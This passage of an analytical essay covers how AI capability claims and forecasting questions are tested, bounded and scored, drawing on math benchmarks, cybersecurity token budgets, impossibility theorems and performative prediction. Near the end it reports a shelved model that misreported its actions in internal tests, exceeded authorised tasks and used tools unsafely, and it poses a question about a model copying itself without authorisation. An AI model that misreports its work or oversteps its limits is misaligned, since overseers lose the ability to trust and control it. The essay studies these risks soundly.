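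Astra first disproved this conjecture during the standard run, but Epoch didn't count the disproof. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software used the prices of the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high. Attempts therefore ran past the $300 limit, to around $550. Epoch later recalculated the costs and excluded the disproof, which had cost $405. With a limit of $500, the same run would have scored 3 out of 68. The software also showed Astra only about half of its actual spending during the run, which may have affected how it paced its work.

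Astra's failures are much less informative than its successes. Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, two to five on each, and none succeeded. After three failures in three attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still 63%. If Astra's true success rate on problem 548 is one in three, it had about a 30% chance of failing all three attempts, in which case Epoch would have listed the problem as unsolved.

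A model can also find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because it had to prove a known result that Lean's library lacked. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability for this reason.

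### How much a bigger budget adds

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of budget more systematically. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI up to 30 million tokens per attempt, let them submit answers repeatedly, and summarised long conversations so the models could keep working. They then compared the resulting scores with the models' scores at the point where published tests usually stop.

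| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so it means about one and a half extra problems solved per model. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro barely rose because its usual token budget was already large. This is fairly good evidence that more tokens used in the same way won't help much, though McFadyen and colleagues caution that using them differently might.

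On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it wasn't. Someone working on a question with no known answer wouldn't have that feedback. The model also got full credit if any submission was correct, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. These choices suit measuring a model's best performance, but they overstate what an ordinary user would get from it.

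The effect on time horizons can be larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the best models can complete cybersecurity tasks of about 2 hours with 80% reliability on a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours on a budget of 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

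It is hard to know when to stop raising the budget in a capability test. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its cybersecurity tasks. If each doubling adds 3 points, going from 40% to 70% takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times the budget. In practice, AISI looks for the point where the score stops rising. Until then, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

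AISI still uses the 2.5 million-token limit to track progress. It explains that without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that their time horizons cannot be calculated. The limit makes models comparable but makes all of them look weaker. It can also distort the comparison, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models from the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

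*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about a test setup unless it describes how testers tried to elicit the capability. This seems right for claims of inability. But a claim of ability doesn't need that description once someone has checked the result, since whether a proof is correct, for example, doesn't depend on how the model came to write it.

### Making both answers reachable

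Question writers usually address this by specifying the budget, method and date. "Can GPT-6 Astra solve three of the 68 problems?" has no clear way to resolve No. "Will GPT-6 Astra solve at least three of the 68 problems in Epoch's standard run, at $300 per problem, by the end of September 2026?" can be resolved, and the answer is No. On the same day, "Has anyone got at least three solutions from GPT-6 Astra by any method?" resolved Yes.

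The other common fix is to ask whether somebody will publicly demonstrate the ability by a certain date, as Levermore did when he graded the 2016 tasks. Such a question allows any method and resolves to No if nobody has succeeded by the deadline. But it is now about what people have shown, which depends on who tries and what they choose to publish.

Sometimes a capability goes unnoticed because nobody has given the problem to a model that can solve it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that two people outside the organisation, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, were the first to get a solution to one of Epoch's open problems, using GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch then ran the problem in its own software, and three other models solved it at least some of the time. These models presumably had the ability before anyone demonstrated it.

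Something similar happened after OpenAI announced in August that Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a post reporting that two models already on the market then proved one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces. This is weaker evidence, because by then people knew which answer to look for, and a chatbot with web search might have found the published proof.

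Companies can also have results they haven't published. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came out together that month, when OpenAI released over 700 proofs.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a model can do something and, if it can, a 50% chance that somebody will publicly demonstrate it by the deadline. The forecaster should then give a 40% chance of a public demonstration by the deadline. A reader who takes this as the chance that the model has the ability will underestimate it by half. If the deadline passes without a demonstration, the question resolves No, but the forecaster should still think the model probably has the ability, because the chance has only dropped from 80% to 67% (0.4 ÷ 0.6).

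Waiting longer doesn't always help, because later models may learn a published solution in training. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest comparing such models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

Demonstrations also give a poor idea of how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". A fixed test like theirs records both successes and failures, so it is worth asking a bounded question alongside a demonstration question. If the bounded question resolves No and the demonstration question resolves Yes, the ability exists but is expensive or hard to bring out.

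### Whether bounded claims are enough for policy

Governments often want to know that a model can't do something, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. Tests may miss such an ability, partly because a prompt or tool nobody has thought of yet could bring out more dangerous behaviour. Critics such as Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart think we can learn little about the actual risk from tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) responds that bounded tests are good enough if policymakers treat the results as lower bounds and leave a safety margin.

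It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Suppose a regulator wants to restrict any model that can complete ten-hour cyberattacks. A test with AISI's smaller budget gives an estimate of two hours. Even if the regulator triples that for safety, the result is only six hours, and the model is not restricted. With the larger budget, the estimate is 14 hours. A margin based on measurements at several budgets would have prevented this mistake, but no measurement can show how much a method not yet invented would add.

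Luca Righetti, whose argument appears in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), holds that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Inferring safety from failure makes sense when the test is easier than the real task. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. A model that can't help an amateur pass the test is unlikely to help the amateur build a weapon.

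Righetti's argument still assumes that the testers got the model's best performance on the easier task. But easier tasks usually need less elicitation, so failing one is better evidence of inability than failing the dangerous task itself. The argument is weakest when the test is only loosely related to the danger, because a model might then help an attacker in ways the test doesn't measure.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide affirmative evidence that a model is safe, as companies do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, a developer would show that it understands how the model reaches its conclusions, but they acknowledge that nobody can do this in practice. AISI has also said that its evaluations can't currently certify a model as safe. A government that insisted on such proof today would therefore be banning these models, whatever their abilities.

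Bounded claims seem most useful when a government knows roughly who might misuse a model and what they can afford. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can limit what each user spends and stop them from retraining it, so a test within those limits covers most of what users could do. If the company releases the model for anyone to download, people can keep trying new methods for years. Computing also gets cheaper, so a finding that nobody can get a dangerous result for less than $10,000 needs an expiry date.

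## What impossibility proofs show about programs and about forecasts

Tests can't show that no prompt will ever get a dangerous result from a model. Some researchers go further and argue that mathematics makes such things unknowable. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) both rely on theorems about what one program can determine about another. If those theorems covered ordinary forecasting questions about AI, many of them would be unresolvable in principle.

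### A program that does the opposite

Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that prints "hello" over and over. It can be hard to tell which a program will do. For example, a few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that isn't the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists. Nobody has proved it, so nobody knows whether the program stops.

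The halting problem asks for a single method that takes any program and any input and correctly works out whether the program will stop. Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that there is no such method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, he used imaginary machines to prove that no general method can decide, for every statement in a basic formal language of logic, whether it is derivable. The proof for halting is short:

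1. Suppose somebody has written a program H that always gives the right answer.
2. Use H to write another program, D. It takes the code of any program and asks H whether that program would stop when given its own code. If H answers "stops", D runs forever. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
3. Now give D its own code. Whatever H answers about D, D does the opposite, so H is wrong. H therefore can't exist.

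A program can still confirm that another program stops, by running it and reporting when it does. If the other program never stops, the first runs forever without reporting anything. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* calls the programs that stop "recursively enumerable" but not "decidable". Capability claims are one-sided in the same way.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to nearly everything about a program's behaviour, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single method can determine for every program whether it behaves that way.

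*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives a simple example, the behaviour of adding one to any number. No method can tell, for every program, whether it does this. Given any program P and input w, we can write a new program that receives a number n, runs P on w, discards the result, and prints n + 1. The new program adds one to every number if P stops on w, and never prints anything if P runs forever. A method that could tell whether any program adds one would therefore solve the halting problem, which no method can do.

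*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof, which works the same way. Almost any other behaviour, such as "prints the user's password", can replace "prints n + 1". If a program that never prints anything has the chosen behaviour, the two cases are reversed.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* gives "harm humans" as an example of a property that Rice's theorem covers. The theorem applies only if harm is defined precisely enough that every program either has the property or lacks it. Most disputes about whether a model is harmful are about that definition or about what people will do with the model's output, and Rice's theorem doesn't apply to either.

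### What the theorems leave open

Both theorems show that no single method works for every program, but an answer for a particular program may still be possible. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes the same point about Rice's theorem. For any one program, either "always print Yes" or "always print No" gives the right answer, though it may be very hard to find out which.

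Busy beavers show how much people can learn case by case. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that runs longest among those of its size that eventually stop. No general method can identify them. But in 2024 an online group called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished working out which two-symbol machines with five internal states stop when started on a blank tape. The busy beaver among them runs for 47,176,870 steps. The group used several methods, and a few machines needed individual proofs. It also found a six-state machine whose halting depends on an unsolved problem in number theory.

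A checker can also be useful without always giving an answer. It might approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest, including some safe ones. Engineers do something similar in formal verification, which uses proofs to check software. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* accepts that this works for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as train scheduling, but not for a superintelligence. Developers could respond by restricting what they build, though this would probably make their systems less useful.

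A time limit, which most forecasting questions already have, helps even more. *Halting problem*, a reference page, points out that anyone can decide whether a program will stop within 100 steps by running it for 100 steps. The question "Will this program ever stop?" may have no way to resolve No, but it always resolves if we add a limit, such as a trillion steps.

An impossibility proof can make a question easier to forecast. One example is the question "Will a company release by 2030 a tool that correctly determines, for every possible program, whether it ever prints a password?" Rice's theorem rules out such a tool, so the forecast should be very close to zero. A company might still claim to have one, so the criteria should let the question resolve yes only if the claim is true.

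### Checking every possible input

The programs in these proofs have no limit on running time or memory, but a language model on its own reads a limited number of tokens and performs a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce the next one. If the software running it also limits the length of its answers, it always stops.

Anyone with a copy of such a model could therefore, in theory, check its behaviour by trying every input. Suppose the question is "Does any prompt of 1,000 tokens make this model print its hidden instructions word for word?" A tester could fix the model's random choices, run it on each possible prompt and search each answer for the instructions. This would take finite time and give a definite answer, so the halting problem does not prevent the question from being resolved.

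The number of prompts is the obstacle. If there are 100,000 possible tokens for each of 1,000 places, there are

100,000^1,000 = (10^5)^1,000 = 10^5,000

different inputs. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If every one of them had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have tested fewer than 10^110 by now, which is practically none of them. And 1,000 tokens is only a page or two of text. Many current models accept hundreds of times as much.

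Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no method gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. A problem is intractable if a method exists but would take far too long. Checking the model by trying every prompt is intractable, so a proof that the general problem is undecidable does not apply to it.

But an intractable problem may have a shortcut. Suppose the software around the model deletes any response that contains the hidden instructions word for word. If the question is about what users see, anyone who reads those few lines of code can tell that the answer is No for all 10^5,000 prompts. The shortcut wouldn't work if the question also counted paraphrases, because a filter that simple couldn't catch them all.

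Researchers have had some success proving properties of neural networks themselves. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. They still proved several properties of networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. Those networks had about 300 units each, so the result is a weak reason for optimism about language models, which are millions of times larger.

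AI agents bring back some of the original problem. A model that can save and reread notes without limit can in principle compute anything a Turing machine can. Limiting the number of steps makes the agent's own computation finite again, but nobody can list everything that websites and people might send it. For a question such as "Will this agent delete a customer's database before 2028?", waiting to see what happens is much easier than working through every possible input.

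### Statements with no proof either way

Mathematicians prove statements from axioms, which they accept without proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, doesn't contradict itself, and can be listed by a program, then some statement can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Such a statement is called independent of the axioms.

The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms of mathematics can't disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it either.

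The Riemann hypothesis is an unproved conjecture from 1859 that would tell mathematicians a great deal about how prime numbers are spread out. There is no particular reason to think that it is independent of the standard axioms, but nobody has ruled this out. That possibility affects two similar forecasting questions very differently.

"Will an AI publish a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2030?" can be resolved whether or not the hypothesis is provable. If the hypothesis is false, independent of the axioms, or true but too hard to prove by then, no correct proof appears and the answer is No. The question's writer has to specify what "verified" means, perhaps that a program such as Lean accepts the proof, and which axioms the proof may use. Without a limit on axioms, an AI could add the hypothesis as an axiom and prove it in one line.

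The question "Could any AI ever prove it?" may not resolve, even with the axioms fixed. It can resolve Yes if somebody finds a proof, or No if somebody disproves the hypothesis or shows that it is independent, assuming the axioms are consistent. But there may be no proof and no way to establish that there is none. An AI that checked every possible proof in order would then search forever, like a program waiting for another program that never stops.

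In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias restated the Riemann hypothesis as a claim about the divisors of each whole number, so if the hypothesis is false, ordinary arithmetic on a single number would be enough to disprove it. If the axioms can't disprove it, no counterexample exists and it must be true. Anyone who showed that it was independent of the axioms would therefore also have shown that it was true, by reasoning that goes beyond the axioms.

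Nobody can currently tell whether the second question is unresolvable in principle or only hard to resolve, which fits Rescher's warning about declaring questions unanswerable. Adding a date to the question would remove the problem, but some people want to know what is provable.

### A learning problem that the axioms don't settle

Independence also occurs in machine learning theory. Shai Ben-David and colleagues found an example in *Learnability can be undecidable* (2019), which the survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) cites.

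Ben-David and colleagues motivate their problem with a website that has to choose which advertisement to show without knowing who will visit. In a simplified version, someone secretly chooses finitely many numbers between 0 and 1 and gives each a probability. A learner sees a fixed number of random draws made with those probabilities. It must then name a finite set of numbers that together carry at least two thirds of the probability, and succeed at least two thirds of the time, whatever the secret choice was.

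They proved that such a learner exists if and only if the number of sizes of infinity between the whole numbers and the points on a line is finite. Under the continuum hypothesis, there are none, so the problem is learnable, but the standard axioms don't settle how many there are.

It is surprising that the question of whether something can be learned from examples can lack a definite answer, but this has almost no consequences for real AI systems. The learner in the theorem can be any mathematical function, even one that no computer could compute, and it has to handle numbers with infinitely many digits. A computer that stores each number in 64 bits can distinguish only finitely many of them, at most 2^64, so the learner could name them all and always be right.

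The theorem therefore does not make a question such as "Will a model learn to diagnose this disease from 1,000 scans by 2030?" unresolvable. Researchers can train models on the scans and test them on new patients.

### Whether a smarter system can be predicted

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its goals, even if they know those goals. He is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats his proof, which is by contradiction:

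1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.

The weak point in Yampolskiy's proof is the inference that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions must be as smart as the agent. Anyone with a copy of a chess program can predict its next move by running the copy with the same settings, without being any good at chess. Yampolskiy could reply that the computer makes the prediction, not the person. That would save the proof, but forecasters are allowed to use computers. A better objection is that, in practice, outsiders rarely have a copy and can't reproduce every input the original will receive.

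Even if the proof works, it covers only precise and consistent prediction of specific actions. A weak player facing a strong chess program can't predict all its moves, because a player who could would play just as well as the program. But the weak player can predict that the program will take an undefended queen, and can be nearly certain that it will win. Most forecasting questions about AI are about results of this kind, such as whether a model will solve a problem, not how it will solve it. Yampolskiy also accepts that people may be able to make better-than-random statistical predictions.

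The halting problem and Rice's theorem add little to his case because they have nothing to do with how intelligent a program is. If they made advanced AI unpredictable, they would also make a lot of very unintelligent software unpredictable. The Goldbach program is a few lines long, and nobody can predict whether it will stop. A superintelligence that had to answer within ten steps would be fairly easy to check. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* notes that the known busy beavers are much simpler than the AI programs people use every day.

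Popper's proof that no predictor can predict its own future results has a similar limitation. In outline, to predict on Monday what it will have calculated by Friday, a machine has to do the calculation first, and it won't finish before Friday. Popper applied this to whole societies, on the grounds that a society is a group of predictors that affect each other, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge.

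The argument is fairly convincing for complete and exact predictions. But a mathematician can say on Monday that she has an 80% chance of finishing a proof by Friday without knowing how the proof will go. A question about a move can also be resolved once the move is made, even if nobody could have predicted it, just as a question about a coin toss can.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In the halting proof, the program D reads a prediction about itself and does the opposite. People can sometimes do this too. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to that road and it fills up.

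Suppose the question is whether an AI system will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack by the end of next year. Let f(p) be the chance that this happens once a site has published a forecast of p. If the forecast had no influence, f(p) would be the same for every p. But suppose laboratories become more cautious as the forecast rises, so that

f(p) = 0.7 − 0.4p.

A forecaster who ignores this effect would publish 0.7, which would be wrong because publishing it lowers the chance to 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.42. Publishing 0.42 instead makes the chance 0.532, and publishing 0.532 makes it about 0.487. These values converge on 0.5, and publishing 0.5 makes the chance exactly 0.5. That forecast is self-consistent, meaning it is still right after people have reacted to it.

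The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions made economic forecasting impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in an article on election forecasts the same year, replied that a correct public forecast can exist. Their one main assumption was that f is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

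Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the idea with a pencil drawing. A square has the forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, both from 0 to 1. The forecast and the chance are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The line f runs from the left edge of the square to the right edge, starting on or above the diagonal and ending on or below it. If f is drawn without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at any such point is self-consistent.

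More than one forecast may be right once published. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Customers read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for how the forecast affects the chance of a run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be right once published. Whoever picks one of them therefore also largely decides whether the bank survives.

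### When no published forecast is right

Now suppose the laboratories have agreed to pause if the published forecast is 0.5 or higher. The chance of the event is 0.2 if they pause and 0.7 if they don't. No published forecast can be right, because any forecast below 0.5 is too low and any forecast of 0.5 or higher is too high.

The question still resolves, because by the deadline a system either has or hasn't carried out such an attack. The site can also score the forecast. The forecaster gets the best expected Brier score, 0.25, by publishing 0.5, which is 30 percentage points above the true chance.

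Critics of the 1954 result have mostly attacked its assumption of continuity. The cosmologist John Barrow objected in a 1998 letter to Times Higher Education that the theorem Simon used can't apply to choices, because people choose between separate options. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that, for this reason, some authors think the result rarely applies to real societies. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) objects instead that Simon's proof rests mainly on its assumptions about society, not on the mathematics.

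These critics are right that mathematics can't show how people will react. But f is a probability, so it doesn't have to jump even when people choose between separate options. For example, forecasters might know that the laboratories will pause at some threshold but not which one, with every value between 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely. The chance of the event then falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.2 as the forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and a forecast of about 0.486 is self-consistent. If the site shows only whole percentages, a forecast of 49% is still close to the resulting chance of 47.5%.

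Finding that forecast by trial and error would be difficult, though. If a forecaster publishes 0.48, the chance becomes 0.5. Publishing 0.5 changes it to 0.45, and publishing 0.45 changes it to 0.575, so each correction overshoots by more than the last. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition for models that companies keep retraining on new data. The retraining reliably converges only if each new version doesn't change the later data too much.

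Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a self-consistent forecast can also fail to exist in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecast is based on a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to get around the jumps by making forecasts partly random. Suppose a forecaster faces many questions like the pause example and publishes 0.49 on about 59% of them and 0.5 on the rest. The average forecast is then about 0.494, and the event happens about 49.4% of the time. Someone who grouped all the forecasts near 50% would find them accurate, even though the event followed 70% of the 49% forecasts and 20% of the 50% forecasts.

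That solution is clever for a company that makes thousands of predictions, but it doesn't help much with a single question about a cyberattack. Perdomo also warns that such accuracy can be worthless. Suppose f(p) = p, so that the probability of an event always equals the published forecast. Publishing 0.5 every time is perfectly accurate, but it gives every event a 50% chance and provides no information about which ones will happen. Publishing 1 would be just as accurate and would make the event certain.

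### Scores that reward influence

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a simple formula for self-fulfilling forecasts, in which publishing a forecast pulls the true chance part of the way towards it. Suppose an AI breakthrough would have a 60% chance with no published forecast, and publishing one pulls the chance halfway, perhaps because investors read it. Then

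f(p) = 0.5 × p + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 + 0.5p.

The self-consistent forecast is 0.6, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Publishing a forecast of 1 raises the true chance to 0.8 and lowers the expected score to 0.20, which is better. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by announcing that the breakthrough is certain, even though there is a 20% chance it won't happen.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under broad conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never self-consistent. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. If there is a limit on how strongly a forecast can affect the outcome, they can design a score for yes-or-no questions that brings the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to self-consistent. They show that this is impossible for questions with three or more answers.

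Prediction markets do better because each trader usually has only a small effect on the price. Oesterheld and colleagues find that in their model the resulting forecasts are self-consistent or close to it. A trader large enough to move the price single-handedly might still have the wrong incentive.

### How much AI forecasts matter

There is some evidence that forecasts affect technology. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry based its plans on it, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. Sarma and colleagues think that optimistic forecasts about AI similarly attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down by discouraging investment.

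Developers also plan to react to what their models can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model that reaches the "critical" level of capability. But this requirement depends on OpenAI's own assessment of the model, not on a number on a forecasting site.

It is hard to measure how much a public forecast adds to the effect of other information. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses this problem in elections, where donors and journalists see polls, debates and market prices at the same time. To isolate the effect of the prices, researchers would need them to move for reasons unrelated to the candidates' real chances. AI forecasts have the same problem, because people at the laboratories usually also see the test result that raises a forecast.

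A site worried that its forecasts will influence outcomes can keep them private until the deadline, which removes most of the influence. But then nobody can use them as a warning. If a published 70% forecast of an attack leads laboratories to prevent it, the forecaster gets a bad score even though the forecast was very useful.

### A question that depends on its own answer

A forecast that changes the outcome doesn't stop a question from resolving, because the resolver looks at what happened, not at the forecast. The trick from the halting proof makes a question unresolvable only if the resolution depends on itself. The simplest case is "Will this question resolve No?" A ruling of Yes is wrong because the question then didn't resolve No, and a ruling of No is wrong because it then did. No evidence could settle the question, so the site can only annul it.

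A question writer could create the same problem by accident with "Will GPT-6 Astra correctly predict how this question resolves?" If Astra predicts No, neither resolution is consistent. If Astra predicts Yes, both are consistent, and the resolver has no fact to check that would decide between them. The writer can fix this by asking Astra to predict how a different question resolves.

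## Questions that no outcome will ever check, and how forecasts on them are scored

Some clear questions will never have an outcome to compare forecasts with. A question may ask what would have happened if events had gone differently, it may depend on a condition that is never met, or nobody may be left to announce the answer.

### A release that didn't happen

OpenAI planned to add a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT in October 2026, but announced in late September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done in internal tests, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when that was unsafe. How would the model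 have performed in public use if OpenAI had released it as planned?

This question may not have an answer. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in the possible situations most like the real one, apart from A happening. But OpenAI could have released the model to everyone with its usual safeguards or to a few customers with extra ones, and it is unclear which is more like what really happened. A question writer can fix this by describing the imagined release in detail.

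Counterfactual questions are harder to deal with when the outcome depends on chance. Suppose nobody tosses a coin. On Lewis's theory, it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed, and also false that it would have landed tails. On Robert Stalnaker's rival theory, it would have landed one way or the other, but nothing determines which. Whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have deleted a customer's database in October also depends partly on chance, such as who would have typed what. There may be a fact about how likely this was, but there is probably no fact about whether it would have happened.

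OpenAI presumably still has the model and could run it on requests that people sent to the older GPT-6 Astra, then count how often each model oversteps. A question about those requests is therefore only hard to resolve. But the test wouldn't show what people would have asked the new model to do, or how attackers would have adapted to it. So the question about public use as a whole is unresolvable in principle, unless its terms let a panel decide.

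Forecasters can sometimes substitute a similar question that can be resolved. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Journal's report didn't name the evaluations. If a question asked about the scores on a named evaluation, OpenAI could resolve it by publishing them.

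A randomised trial can also help. *AI safety forecasting questions* asks how many AI researchers an organisation would cause to leave capabilities work by 2034 if it spent $5 million a year advising them on other jobs. Nobody can observe the same researcher both with and without the advice, but the organisation could offer it to a random half of 2,000 applicants. If 120 of the advised group and 80 of the others left, the best estimate would be that the advice caused about 40 departures, even though nobody could tell which 40. Similarly, a company could give a random sample of willing customers early access to a model, if it considered the model safe enough for them.

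### A condition that never comes

Metaculus has a series of questions about the world five years after AGI. One of them, by will_aldred (2024), is *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* In November 2025 its 44 forecasters gave this an 11% chance. Forecasters on a related question gave a 1.8% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI.

If AGI never arrives, there will be no date five years after it on which to check the question about philosophical competence. That question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036, so AGI has to arrive by the start of 2031 for the five years to have passed. In early 2026, Metaculus's median date for AGI was about 2033, so its forecasters seem to think AGI will probably not arrive in time. Metaculus could still extend the deadline.

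Forecasting sites usually annul a conditional question, such as "If A happens, will B happen?", when A doesn't happen. Forecasts on it then aren't scored, and no one has to decide what would have happened. Each forecast is a probability of B given A, written P(B | A), and a forecaster can have good reasons for it even if A never happens.

Annulling a conditional question when its condition isn't met weakens the incentive to be accurate. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes q but reports p raises their expected loss by (p − q)² on an ordinary question. If the question counts only when a condition with probability c is met, the increase is c(p − q)². Reporting 50% instead of 80% therefore adds 0.09 to the expected loss on an ordinary question, but only 0.0009 if the condition has a 1% chance. Reporting q still gives the lowest expected loss, but the forecaster has hardly any reason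 to do the research.

A conditional question is more likely to resolve if its condition is more likely to be met. Instead of asking about "five years after AGI", a writer could ask about the year after METR first reports a time horizon above some threshold. The answer is useful only to the extent that this milestone resembles AGI.

A conditional question can mislead people about causes even when it resolves. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of COVID-19 deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying, so a forecaster may expect more deaths if there is a mandate, even while believing that masks save lives.

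The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose OpenAI will release GPT-6.1 Astra in 2027 only if it can repair the model first. Forecasters might give a 5% chance of a serious incident if the model is released in 2027, but might have given 30% if OpenAI had released the unrepaired version in October 2026. Someone who took the 5% as evidence that the shelved October release was safe would greatly underestimate its risk.

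Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by having forecasters assume that a policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same at first. The forecasters then estimate the policy's effect, which is what an official wants to know. But if the government doesn't adopt the policy, there will never be an outcome to check the forecast against.

A condition can also be too vague. *AI safety forecasting questions* asks how likely the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing is to send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet. It suggests two ways to make this precise. Forecasters can assume a typical amount of safety work and regulation, which is easier to think about, but each of them will imagine something different. Or they can average over every scenario s:

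P(copies) = Σ P(s) × P(copies | s)

If there is a 90% chance that the developer is careful, which makes the risk 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is careless, which makes the risk 20%, the average risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%. The risk in the typical scenario is 0.1%, so two forecasters who agree on all these numbers could give answers that differ by a factor of about 20 if one reports the average and the other reports the typical scenario.

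### Nobody left to announce the answer

If AGI arrives, humans will either be extinct five years later or not, but a website can score forecasts on this question only if they survive. In that case, a forecaster who thinks extinction has a 20% chance will get a Brier score of 0.04 for reporting 20% and a perfect 0 for reporting 0%. The best strategy is therefore to report 0%, whatever the forecaster believes. Some people answer honestly anyway, but the scoring gives them no reason to, so the 1.8% forecast on Metaculus should be read with some caution.

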